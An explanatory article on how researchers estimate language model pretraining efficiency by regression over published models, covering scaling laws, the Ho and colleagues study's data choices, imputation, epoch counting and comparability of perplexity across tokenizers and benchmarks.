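# Estimating language model pretraining efficiency by regression across published models

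## What the regression measures and why it is used

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers produce one mainly by pretraining, in which they run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Since 2012 developers have made these training runs far larger, and researchers have also changed the design of the networks, the training procedure and the choice of text. Researchers use regression to estimate the effect of those changes on pretraining efficiency. They collect test scores that many teams have published, relate the scores to each model's size, training data and release date, and work out how much less computation a later model needs for the same score.

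The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Models of AI takeoff, which forecast how fast AI would advance once AI systems did the research themselves, take a rate of this kind as an input. Such forecasts also depend on estimates of the returns to AI research. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI essay by one of the same authors, traces the usual estimates of those returns back to this figure, rounded to a threefold efficiency gain a year.

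### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. For language models, it is well approximated by six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, where a token is the unit of text (a word or a fragment of one) that the model reads and predicts. The factor is six because, for each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. A model with one billion parameters and ten billion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

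Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the cross-entropy loss. The loss is in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the same model would have a perplexity of 20, as if each prediction were a draw among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better predictions.

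A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as training runs grow. Most of this work is based on the law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, usually called Chinchilla after their model. It treats loss as the sum of a floor that no model can get below, a term that shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and a term that shrinks as the amount of training data grows. The shrinking terms follow power laws, so each doubling of parameters or data cuts the corresponding term by the same fraction, and successive equal reductions in loss take more and more compute.

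Regression fits a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size, training data and date. Given many models for which all of these are known, it finds the coefficients that bring the predictions as close as possible to the observed losses. Each coefficient estimates how the loss changes with one variable while the others stay the same. Regression is used here because several of these variables changed at once over the history of language models.

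### Compute saved at fixed performance

Computer scientists judge a sorting algorithm by the number of operations it needs to sort a list of a given length. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) argued for judging neural networks in the same way, by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, because gains in score are hard to compare. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder than raising it from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Under this definition, algorithmic progress is a fall over time in the compute needed, whatever the cause.

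The definition counts gains from any cause, including new architectures, better optimisers, and cleaner or better-chosen text. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text. The definition covers only pretraining, so it excludes gains from later fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason step by step. A lower loss also does not translate directly into skill at particular tasks. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach does not measure progress on work such as coding and mathematics problems.

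Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference year. In a takeoff framework from Open Philanthropy, for example, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. Epoch AI explains the idea by plotting capability against training compute. A better design shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. A single number for that shift makes sense only if the old and new curves are parallel. If the newer design has a steeper curve, the gain depends on the amount of compute. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that gains that are equal at every scale make up only a minor share of the total.

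Researchers usually report algorithmic progress as a doubling time, the number of months it takes to halve the compute needed for a given performance, which is the same as doubling effective compute. A doubling time of T months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/T). For eight months the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so a result that took 100 units of compute would take about 35 a year later. A threefold gain a year corresponds to a doubling time of 7.6 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that hardware capacity doubles every two years, gives only a 1.4-fold gain a year. The same progress looks modest in test scores, where Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of it reduces perplexity by around 10%.

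Halving a short doubling time raises the yearly factor much more than halving a long one. Going from 16 months to 8 raises it from 1.7 to 2.8, while going from 4 months to 2 raises it from 8 to 64. The conference version of the paper by Ho and colleagues gives an interval of around 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly factors from 64 down to 1.5.

Takeoff models can contain the rate without stating it as a doubling time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that effective compute rose about tenfold a year and that half of recent AI progress came from software, which they take to include fine-tuning and other work after pretraining. Half of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 3.2 a year, or a doubling about every seven months.

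### Two explanations for one fall in loss

When a newer model has a lower loss than an older one, it is usually both larger and better designed. Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 paper plots 231 models by date, size and perplexity, but according to its caption, the plot leaves unclear how much of the improvement comes from scale and how much from efficiency. Both grew over the same period. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled roughly every six months, which is close to their own estimate of the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency.

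The regression has to separate the effect of better design on a model's loss from the effect of more compute. Suppose a model from 2018 took 10²⁰ FLOP to train and has a loss of 3.2, and a model from 2020 took 10²¹ FLOP and has a loss of 2.9. The loss fell by 0.3 in two years while compute rose tenfold. If one knew how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by itself, one could subtract that amount from 0.3 and attribute the rest to better design. The same relationship between compute and loss would then show how much extra compute would have had the same effect as the better design.

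| Fall in loss from tenfold compute alone | Remainder credited to design | Efficiency gain over two years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 10-fold | 7 months |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.2-fold | 14 months |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.6-fold | 36 months |

The same pair of models can yield anything from seven months to three years, depending on the assumed effect of compute. The calculation uses that effect twice, first to find the size of the remainder and then to convert it, and a weaker effect makes algorithms look better both times. Two models are not enough to determine the effect. A larger collection helps if some models of the same age differ in size and some of the same size differ in age, and a regression uses whatever variation of this kind exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a regression in almost exactly this form, with a capability score in place of loss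 and with training compute and release date as the explanatory variables. It also warns that algorithmic improvement probably tracks compute so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

### From retraining to regression

Hernandez and Brown retrained models instead of using a regression of this sort. They took open-source versions of image classifiers that appeared after AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, and trained each one from scratch. They then counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's score on the ImageNet picture collection, where the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

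Retraining allows a clean comparison, but only at levels of performance that older methods had already reached. Measuring how much compute a 2012 design would need to match the best system of 2019 would be too expensive. Hernandez and Brown thought this limitation made their figure an underestimate, and they suggested extrapolating scaling laws in such cases.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a regression instead of retraining models. They objected that retraining to a fixed performance target gives an answer that depends on the target, since old designs can reach an easy one with a little more compute but may need arbitrarily large amounts to reach a hard one. They also wanted to observe each design at the scale it was built for. For example, when the researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature version of a modern transformer network only the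 compute of a 1989 digit-recognition network, it performed poorly.

Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing collection of 124 published ImageNet models, kept at most three models from any one paper, and left out re-implementations. Few papers report training compute, so they estimated it from the architecture and the number of training passes, or from the hardware and the training time. Their formula treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped terms, one for effective compute and one for effective data, and lets each term improve steadily with the calendar year. In the compute term, the fitted coefficient is 0.159 on the year and 0.154 on the natural logarithm of compute. One year therefore has the same effect as adding 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, to the logarithm, which means multiplying compute by 2.8, or doubling it about every eight months. They report a doubling time of 8.95 months, the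 mean over many refits on resampled copies of the data, with an interval from under four months to just over two years. The yearly improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero.

The nine-month estimate comes from a data set so small that several distinct solutions fit it about equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had to restrict the coefficients in advance to keep some of the refits from producing unrealistic values. They assumed a constant pace because they had too few models to estimate a changing one, and they warn against reading their result as evidence that the pace was constant.

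It is also unclear why their figure is so much shorter than 16 months. One explanation they give is that AlexNet's score is a low target. But in their own appendix the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level on the stricter measure they use, and 5.4 months for a target of 84%. It falls to 0.7 months only at 88%, near the best models of the time. An easy target therefore explains little of the gap. Their other explanation is that re-implementations of old models benefit unnoticed from faster software libraries. This applies only weakly to Hernandez and Brown, who counted operations, because a faster library performs the same operations in less time.

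Ho and colleagues applied the approach to language models. They measured loss instead of accuracy and used three standard test sets (two from Wikipedia, plus Penn Treebank) instead of ImageNet. Their formula was the Chinchilla scaling law with added terms for the release date.

Regression is attractive for language models largely because the evidence is already published. Ho and colleagues drew on about 200 papers and had to run evaluations themselves for only 25 models, whereas retraining a decade of language models at the relevant sizes would be very expensive. The published results also go back to the recurrent networks of 2012, and each model was tuned by its own developers. A regression does not need a single target score, and it captures many small improvements that no one has tested separately. Because it measures these improvements together, it is of little use for crediting a particular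 invention, and Ho and colleagues recommend experiments for that purpose.

To estimate pretraining efficiency, researchers first collect the test perplexity, parameter count, amount of training data and publication date of each usable model. They then make the perplexities comparable, since teams tokenize text differently and test on different texts. Next they choose a formula called an augmented scaling law, which adds to a scaling law the assumption that efficiency can grow with release date. They fit this formula to the data and use the fitted coefficients to calculate how long efficiency takes to double.

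To judge how far to trust the estimate, researchers then check whether release date and training compute vary separately enough in the data for a regression to distinguish their effects, which individual models drive the result, and how wide the interval around it should be. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose their compute partly according to how good their algorithms are, which would bias the estimate no matter how many models the data included. Finally, researchers compare the estimate with matched pairs of models, with retraining experiments, and with estimates on newer models and broader measures of capability.

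## Assembling the data set of published models

The regression needs four facts about each model: its test perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. Some papers omit one or more of these, so whoever assembles the data has to decide how to fill the gaps and which models to leave out. They also have to decide how to count training text that a model reads many times. Ho and colleagues' decisions on these points affect the estimated doubling time, in one case by more than a factor of two.

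### From 410 models to 231

They looked for papers that report perplexity on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, and collected about 410 models from 226 papers. The two WikiText benchmarks share a test text, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set. They also ran 25 evaluations themselves with an open-source testing framework, which they could do only for models whose developers had released the model itself.

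Of the 410 models, 370 came with all four facts, and the final sample has 231. It consists of 103 transformers (the design behind almost all current large language models) and 127 others, mostly older recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, since these two groups add up to 230. In the main text, Ho and colleagues describe 231 as the number left once they require the four facts, but in the appendix 370 models meet that requirement. They also say in one place that limiting the number of models per paper removed about 50 models, and in another that it removed about 35. Some 90 to 105 more must have been dropped for other reasons, which they don't break down by number.

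A reader who wants the exact sample needs the data files. Epoch AI's public GitHub repository, lm-algorithmic-progress, contains the paper's code, and Ho and colleagues say it also contains the data.

The sample is small for this regression. Refitting the formula to the non-transformers alone gave a central estimate of 8.8 months for the doubling time, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency fell, so this half of the data does not establish whether efficiency rose or fell.

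### What the filters remove

If a paper described one model, Ho and colleagues recorded it. If it described several, they recorded a model only when its training or test benchmark differed from the others', when its size was drastically different, or when it used a significantly different algorithm. From papers with ten or more models they left some out. They gave priority to the lowest perplexity in each category, which authors often print in bold, and they skipped minor variants and ablations that did not change the parameter count. (An ablation is a version of a model with one component removed or altered, to show what that component contributes.)

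Choosing the model with the lowest perplexity from each paper selects partly for luck. If papers always compared about the same number of variants, this would lower every recorded loss by a similar amount and leave the trend unchanged. But if later papers tried more variants, their losses would be lowered more, and the difference would appear in the regression as algorithmic progress. There is some evidence against a large effect. Ho and colleagues also ran a version of the analysis that includes all the models from each paper and allows for the correlation among them. It gave a doubling time of 8.1 months instead of 8.4, and in the later conference version 4.5 instead of 6.1. If selecting the best models had exaggerated progress, we would expect the doubling time to lengthen when the other models were included. The test is not clean, though, because including them also changes the weight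 of each paper.

They then kept at most three models per paper. Without a limit, a single publication could dominate. They had initially taken 14 models from the paper on OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. But the limit also discards useful evidence. Models that share a design and release date but differ in size are about the best evidence there is on the effect of scale alone, which the regression has trouble separating from the effect of time. How much of this evidence is lost depends on which three models stay. The smallest and the largest together carry most of the information about scale, but the three with the lowest perplexity would probably all be large.

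Ho and colleagues excluded models that used any of five groups of techniques. They expected these models to scale differently from the others, and in particular to reach the lowest loss for a given amount of compute at a different balance of parameters and data. A simpler reason to exclude them is that the recorded parameters and training data would understate what the models used.

| Excluded technique | How it works | What the record would miss |
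|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model looks up passages in a stored collection of text while it predicts | The stored text |
| Pruning and other compression | Developers train a larger model, then remove or shrink parameters | Compute for the larger model |
| Distillation | A small model learns to imitate a bigger one | Compute for the bigger model |
| Architecture search | A program trains many candidate designs and keeps the best | Compute for the rejected candidates |
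| Cache | The model stores what it has just read in the test text and adjusts its predictions to it | Information taken from the test text |

Excluding distilled and pruned models is easy to defend because part of their saving comes from how compute is counted. Excluding models found by architecture search is harder to judge. Other developers can use a better design without repeating the search that found it, which is a real gain under the broad definition of algorithmic progress. Leaving these models out makes the estimate slightly conservative, if it has any effect.

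In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues did not filter out models that had trained on the benchmark's own text. For the conference version, they sorted all the models by what they had trained on. About 2% had trained on neither the benchmark's training text nor its test text, about 85% on only the training text, and about 13% on both. A model trained on the test text may predict it well from memory. Refitting to the 85% gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with 6.1 for the full sample, so the models trained on the test text do not seem to drive the result.

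### Filling in missing values

Ho and colleagues imputed missing values, meaning they replaced them with estimates. They did this most often for parameter counts. When a paper gave no count but built on a well-known model, they used that model's count. Otherwise they looked for other papers that mention the model's size, and for some recurrent networks they calculated it from the architecture.

Calculating a model's parameter count from its architecture is straightforward but depends on details. For example, an LSTM recurrent network with two layers of 650 units each has about 4 × (650 × 650 + 650 × 650 + 650), or 3.4 million, parameters per layer. With the 10,000-word vocabulary usual for Penn Treebank, the table that turns words into vectors has another 6.5 million, and so does the table that turns the network's output into word probabilities, for a total of 19.8 million. Many designs use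 one table for both purposes, which reduces the total to 13.3 million. If a paper doesn't report whether the model shares the table, the imputed size can be off by half.

Random errors like this in parameter counts or data sizes tend to shorten the estimated doubling time rather than average out. Recorded differences in size that aren't real have no effect on loss, so the regression underestimates how much size matters. That makes algorithms look better, as the example of the 2018 and 2020 models showed. The amount of bias can't be estimated without knowing how large the errors are.

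Ho and colleagues generally recorded the size of the pretraining text, plus any text used for fine-tuning. They also had to impute the number of epochs, or full passes through the training text, when a paper did not give it. To do this, they multiplied the number of tokens per sequence by the number of sequences per batch and the number of training steps, then divided by the number of tokens in the training text. For example, a model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens reads about 3.3 billion tokens. WikiText-103 has about 103 million training tokens, so this is about 32 epochs. Many papers omit one of these figures as well, and the number of epochs remained unknown for about 90 records.

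### Where the data are thin

The sample nominally starts in 2012, but it includes few models from before 2017, and the earliest one with known training compute dates from 2014. The 231 models span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, but about 80% of the known values lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The logarithmic midpoint of that range is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens. Ho and colleagues put the training compute of frontier models at 10²⁵ FLOP at the time of writing, a thousand times the top of the range.

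Most of the evidence comes from models small enough for a university group to train, so applying the result to the largest models is an extrapolation. The missing records are probably not a random selection, because developers of the largest commercial models often don't disclose the size of the model or its training data. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed neither for GPT-4. If those developers also had better algorithms than the ones who publish, the sample would miss part of the progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues found that dozens of different formulas fit their data and gave a wide range of rates of progress. They wrote in their summary for Epoch AI that it will be hard to do better “without substantially more and better data”.

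### How to count the training data

The last decision is how to count training data for models that train on the same text more than once. This matters because some benchmark training sets are tiny. Penn Treebank's has fewer than a million words, and Ho and colleagues found papers that report between 100 and 1,000 epochs. A model trained on Penn Treebank for 1,000 epochs processes nearly a billion words, and it is not obvious whether its training data should count as one million words or one billion.

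"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tries three definitions of the amount of training data. The first is data set size, which counts each token once however many times it is used in training. Erdil and Besiroglu used this definition for image classifiers. The second is tokens seen, which is data set size times the number of epochs. Hoffmann and colleagues used it in the Chinchilla scaling law, and it is also the quantity used to calculate training compute, because every pass takes as much compute as the first. The third is tokens seen with diminishing returns, which gives repeated passes less weight because Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repetition helps much less after about four epochs.

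For the second and third definitions, they either dropped the records with unknown epochs or assumed one epoch for each. The table gives the median doubling time in months over 100 refits on resampled data, with the range containing the middle 95% of the refits. The right-hand column gives the same calculation from the conference version, done after they rechecked the data and corrected errors.

| Training data counted as | Records with unknown epochs | First version, March 2024 | Conference version |
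|---|---|---|---|
| Data set size | Not affected | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen | Dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen | One epoch assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | Dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | One epoch assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

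In the first version, the median doubling times for efficiency range from 3.5 to 9.2 months, equivalent to yearly gains of almost 11-fold to 2.5-fold. Ho and colleagues called these results broadly consistent because the intervals overlap, but the intervals are so wide that overlap is a weak test of consistency.

Tokens seen should plausibly give a shorter doubling time than data set size, because early models often trained many times over on a small benchmark set, while later ones trained on large collections of web text, usually once. Counting only data set size understates the resources early models used, and so understates the improvement since then. Counting every token seen corrects this, but it treats the hundredth reading of a sentence as equal to the first, which makes early models look too inefficient and overstates the rate of progress. With diminishing returns the estimate should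 fall between the two, and it does in both versions when the records with unknown epochs are left out.

However, unknown epochs confound the comparison. Dropping the roughly 90 records with unknown epochs removes nearly 40% of the sample, so the fall from 8.4 to 3.5 months combines the effects of a new definition and a smaller sample. Fitting the formula with data set size to only the records with known epochs would separate the two effects, but neither version's table includes that fit. Assuming one epoch keeps the whole sample, but it makes tokens seen equal to data set size for the imputed records, which hides any difference the definition makes for them. The assumption is also likely to be wrong for models trained on small benchmark sets.

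In the conference version, the median doubling time for efficiency, using tokens seen and assuming one epoch, fell from 9.1 months to 1.7, which would be a gain of more than 130-fold a year. The interval now includes negative values. Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in efficiency with this version of the regression and concluded that assuming one epoch may be a poor choice there. They now describe the estimates as highly noisy.

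The corrections also moved the main estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months, or from a 2.7-fold to a 3.9-fold gain a year. Ho and colleagues give the second review of the data as one reason for the change. As they point out, the change is well within the uncertainty they had already reported, but they do not say how many records they changed or which ones. The "about eight months" in the abstract did not change because it reflects a median over several formulas, which moved only from 7.8 to 7.5 months.

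They kept data set size as their definition for simplicity, but noted in the conference version that a definition with diminishing returns would also be feasible. On the corrected data, the two definitions give almost the same median, 6.1 and 5.8 months, if models with an unknown number of epochs are assumed to have trained for one. Without that assumption, the diminishing-returns median is 3.4 months.

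## Making perplexity comparable across tokenizers and test texts

A published perplexity depends on the model's size, training data and date, but also on how the developers split the test text into tokens, how they cleaned it, and how much preceding text the model could use for each prediction. If developers changed these practices over the years, some of the measured fall in loss came from the way they scored models rather than from better training.

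### Loss per token, per word and per byte

Papers usually report loss and perplexity per token. The total log loss of a text, summed over its tokens, equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text. A tokenizer that splits the same text into a different number of tokens changes the perplexity per token even if the model assigns the text the same probability.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokenizer produces 1.3 tokens per word. On a text of 1,000 words, the model makes 1,300 predictions, for a total log loss of 2,600 nats. The table divides that total by three counts, assuming an average of 5.2 bytes per word, including the space.

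| Unit | Number in the text | Loss per unit (nats) | Perplexity per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1,300 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Word | 1,000 | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Byte | 5,200 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

All three rows describe the same predictions. In general, loss per word equals loss per token times the number of tokens per word, so perplexity per word equals perplexity per token raised to that number (7.4 to the power 1.3 is 13.5). *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (Bauwens, 2024) derives the equivalent rule for characters, in which bits per character equal the natural logarithm of perplexity per token times the number of tokens per character, divided by ln 2.

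Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a small difference in token counts can change it a lot when the loss is high. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compares two sub-word tokenizers, which build a vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text. One merges the most frequent pairs, and the other chooses pairs by a statistical test. On the test text, perplexity per token was 324 with the first and 284 with the second, a fall of 12%, but bits per character improved by only 0.9%. The second tokenizer produced about 1.5% more tokens from the same text, which lowers the average loss per token. At a loss of nearly 6 nats per token, each 1% reduction in loss lowers perplexity by almost 6%.

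The effect is also large among well-known models. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy scored models from five families on WikiText-2 and converted every score to the token count of Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer. The tokenizer of the Mixtral models, from the French company Mistral AI, produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, which had made the smaller Mixtral model look better than it was. The conversion raised that model's perplexity by 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99. The perplexity of Google's largest Gemma 3 model rose only from 4.74 to 4.90, so it went from clearly worse than the smaller Mixtral to slightly better. On the line Taylor and McCoy fitted through 13 of the models, a 21.6% difference in perplexity corresponds to nearly doubling the number of parameters. They tested only one text and assume that redistributing the total loss over a common number of tokens is fair.

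*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) traces this problem to a 2012 paper on speech recognition, which noted that word perplexities from vocabularies of different sizes are not comparable. It credits a 2019 blog post by Sabrina Mielke with the general principle that a measure allows comparison across tokenizers if its denominator depends only on the text, as the number of words, characters or bytes does. Recent work on tokenizers follows this principle. *zip2zip* (2025), on models that adapt their tokens to the text they are reading, uses perplexity per byte. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026) uses bits per character and includes perplexity per token only as a secondary figure.

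Schaeffer and Koyejo accept that bits per byte measures how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text, but they argue that it is not neutral between tokenizers. They consider untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The bits per byte of such a model is the number of tokens per byte times the logarithm (base 2) of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary reduces the first factor and raises the second, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the product was lowest, at 3.24 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and it was 3.93 with a vocabulary of about a million. The tokenizer turns common strings into single tokens, so it captures something about English before the model is trained.

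This criticism matters less for measuring algorithmic progress than for choosing a tokenizer. Under the broad definition, a tokenizer that encodes English more compactly is an improvement that the regression should count, so bits per byte would be a suitable measure. The value of such a gain is less clear. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers and found that bits per byte had almost no correlation with scores on a grammar test (+0.02) and only a weak one with scores on a mathematics test (−0.30).

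A model could produce the same text from many token sequences, but perplexity is calculated from only the standard one. According to work that Schaeffer and Koyejo review, the standard sequence usually accounts for almost all of the text's probability, except on unfamiliar kinds of text or long, complex words. Converting perplexity from tokens to words or bytes is therefore nearly exact for ordinary text, as long as both models are evaluated on the same text.

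### Closed vocabularies and unknown words

Many older models predict different text from newer ones. They have a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of whole words, and a single unknown-word symbol replaces every word outside the list. The model only has to predict that some rare word comes next, not which one.

Suppose 3 words in every 100 are outside a closed-vocabulary model's vocabulary, and the model has a loss of 3 nats each time it predicts the unknown-word symbol. A sub-word model, which can spell out any word from smaller pieces, might have a loss of 12 nats on each of those words. The difference is 27 nats per 100 words, or 0.27 nats per word, which makes the sub-word model's perplexity per word 31% higher even if the two models are equally good on the other 97 words. Converting both scores to loss per word does not remove this difference. Removing it would require scoring the closed-vocabulary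 model on the original text, with an additional model to spell out the rare words.

Closed vocabularies favor old models when perplexity is compared per word, while the usual perplexity per token favors sub-word models. The size of each bias depends on the text and the vocabulary.

### Three benchmarks and their constants

The three benchmarks that Ho and colleagues use all began as word-level tests. Penn Treebank consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles, which language modelling papers use in lower case, without punctuation, and with one symbol in place of every number. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 consist of Wikipedia articles and keep capitals, punctuation and numbers. Ho and colleagues give typical vocabularies of roughly 10,000 words for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. The two WikiText benchmarks share their test articles, but the word-level version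 of WikiText-2 has more unknown-word symbols because its smaller vocabulary omits more of the words in those articles.

Ho and colleagues adjust for these differences in the regression by giving each benchmark its own constants, which scale the formula's parameter term and data term. The scaling exponents and the rate of progress are the same for all three benchmarks. Without the constants, a shift in the literature from a harder test text to an easier one would look like algorithmic progress.

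The constants can correct for anything that scales every model's loss on a benchmark by the same factor, including a difference in units. If every model on WikiText-103 reported loss per token at 1.3 tokens per word, while models elsewhere reported loss per word, all the WikiText-103 losses would be lower by a factor of 1.3, and the constants would correct for this exactly.

A constant for each benchmark cannot absorb differences between models on the same benchmark. If early models on WikiText-103 used whole words and later ones used sub-words, a single constant would have to fit both groups, and the release-date terms would absorb some of the gap between them. A constant also captures only a difference in level, so it could not represent, for instance, models improving faster on Wikipedia than on newspaper text.

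The estimated constants are uncertain. In the conference version by Ho and colleagues, the data term is about 21% larger for Penn Treebank than for WikiText-103, and about 18% larger for WikiText-2. Both 90% intervals run from roughly no difference to more than 50% larger. The central estimates for the parameter term do not differ between the benchmarks.

### How much the scoring changed

Ho and colleagues list several factors other than model quality that change perplexity scores on these benchmarks, and they roughly estimate the size of each effect. Their estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, or 0.105 nats of loss, puts these effects on one scale. A one-time 30% drop in perplexity (0.357 nats) is equivalent to 3.4 years of progress.

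| Difference between evaluations | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-word instead of word vocabulary | About 30% lower | 3.4 years |
| Undoing word-level artifacts in WikiText-103 | About 10% lower | 1 year |
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data | 32% lower (8.27 to 5.59) | 3.7 years |
| Larger stride | About 10% higher | 0.9 years in the opposite direction |
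| Longer context | Falls a little every year | 0.1 to 0.6 years, each year |

The 30% drop in perplexity from sub-word tokenization was measured on an LSTM network whose architecture stayed the same. Much of such a drop can come from measuring perplexity per token instead of per word. If a model's perplexity is 100 per word, a tokenizer that produces 8% more tokens than words lowers it to about 70 per token, even if the model predicts the text no better. Ho and colleagues expect the switch to sub-word tokenization to appear in their data as a one-time change that may exaggerate progress from around 2018, when OpenAI released its first GPT model.

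The preparation of WikiText's articles left word-level artifacts, such as a space before each comma and special markers around the hyphens in compound words. A model trained on ordinary web text has rarely seen these patterns, so it predicts them poorly. OpenAI's researchers removed these artifacts before scoring GPT-2 in 2019, and Ho and colleagues put the gain at about 10%. They add that some developers let a model adapt to the test text during scoring, which sometimes has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues excluded cache models, which should have removed some of these cases.

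In a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources while keeping the amount of training text fixed lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Wikipedia's share of this drop is unknown because the other sources were added with it. Ho and colleagues think the effect shows up in a few models with unusually poor WikiText scores, including GPT-2, from the years when developers had begun to pretrain on web text but did not yet commonly include Wikipedia. They also note that the earliest models often trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which is closer to the test text than web pages are. Since that helps the early models, they call the overall direction of the training-data effect somewhat ambiguous.

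When a test text is longer than a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, evaluators score the text in windows that may overlap. The stride is the distance between the starts of consecutive windows. If the window and stride are both 1,024 tokens, the windows do not overlap, and the first token in each has no preceding text to help predict it. With a stride of 512, the model scores only the second half of each window after the first, so those predictions have at least 512 tokens of context, but it has to process about twice as many windows. Evaluators of larger models began using longer strides to save compute, which raises perplexity by about 10% at realistic settings and makes recent models look worse than they are.

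### Longer context as error or as progress

Unlike the other items, context length has grown steadily. Ho and colleagues combined published relations between context length and loss, from Meta's work on Llama 2 and an earlier OpenAI paper on scaling laws, with rough figures for typical context lengths over time. They estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts is 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress, though they describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope.

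They do not treat this as an error to remove, because they think longer contexts may be one of the main ways in which algorithms have improved. They note that researchers developed several recent methods specifically to handle long contexts. FlashAttention (2022), for example, reduced the time and memory needed to process long sequences.

The gain from a longer context counts as algorithmic progress if a better algorithm lets a model use more context for the same compute, but not if an evaluator simply gives the same model a longer window at test time. Longer contexts also cause compute to be underestimated, because the estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the operations a transformer uses to compare each token with earlier ones, which increase with context length. A developer who uses more compute to get a longer context therefore appears more efficient in the data.

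The doubling time changes a lot across the range of 10% to 60%. If the scaling exponents stay the same, it is roughly inversely proportional to the yearly fall in loss. Removing 10% of that fall would lengthen the first version's doubling time from 8.4 months to about 9.3 months, and removing 60% would lengthen it to 21 months.

### Random noise and drift over time

Evaluation differences unrelated to release date add scatter to the losses, which widens the interval around the estimated doubling time but does not bias the estimate. For example, if evaluators in 2014 and 2022 were equally likely to undo the word-level artifacts, that choice would only add noise. Random errors in perplexity are therefore less harmful than random errors in parameter counts and data sizes, which tend to shorten the estimated doubling time.

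Drift is a change in how models are scored that correlates with release date, and a regression cannot separate it from algorithmic progress without further information. Ho and colleagues expect most differences in preprocessing and stride to act as noise, though they allow that improvements in preprocessing over time might inflate their estimate. Most of the drift identifiable from their list, including sub-word tokenization, the addition of Wikipedia and longer contexts, favours later models, although longer strides favour earlier ones.

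Their main defence is that a 10% fall in perplexity each year is much larger than year-to-year changes in evaluation could plausibly produce. This is reasonable for small, gradual changes but weaker for a large one-time shift, because a regression spreads the shift over the whole period. Suppose the models were spread evenly over eleven years and all switched to sub-word tokens halfway through. The 30% drop alone would steepen a straight trend fitted to their losses by about 0.05 nats a year, almost half of the 0.105 nats that Ho and colleagues attribute to a year of progress. If only one in five of the later models switched, the effect would be 0.01 nats a year, or about a tenth of the yearly gain.

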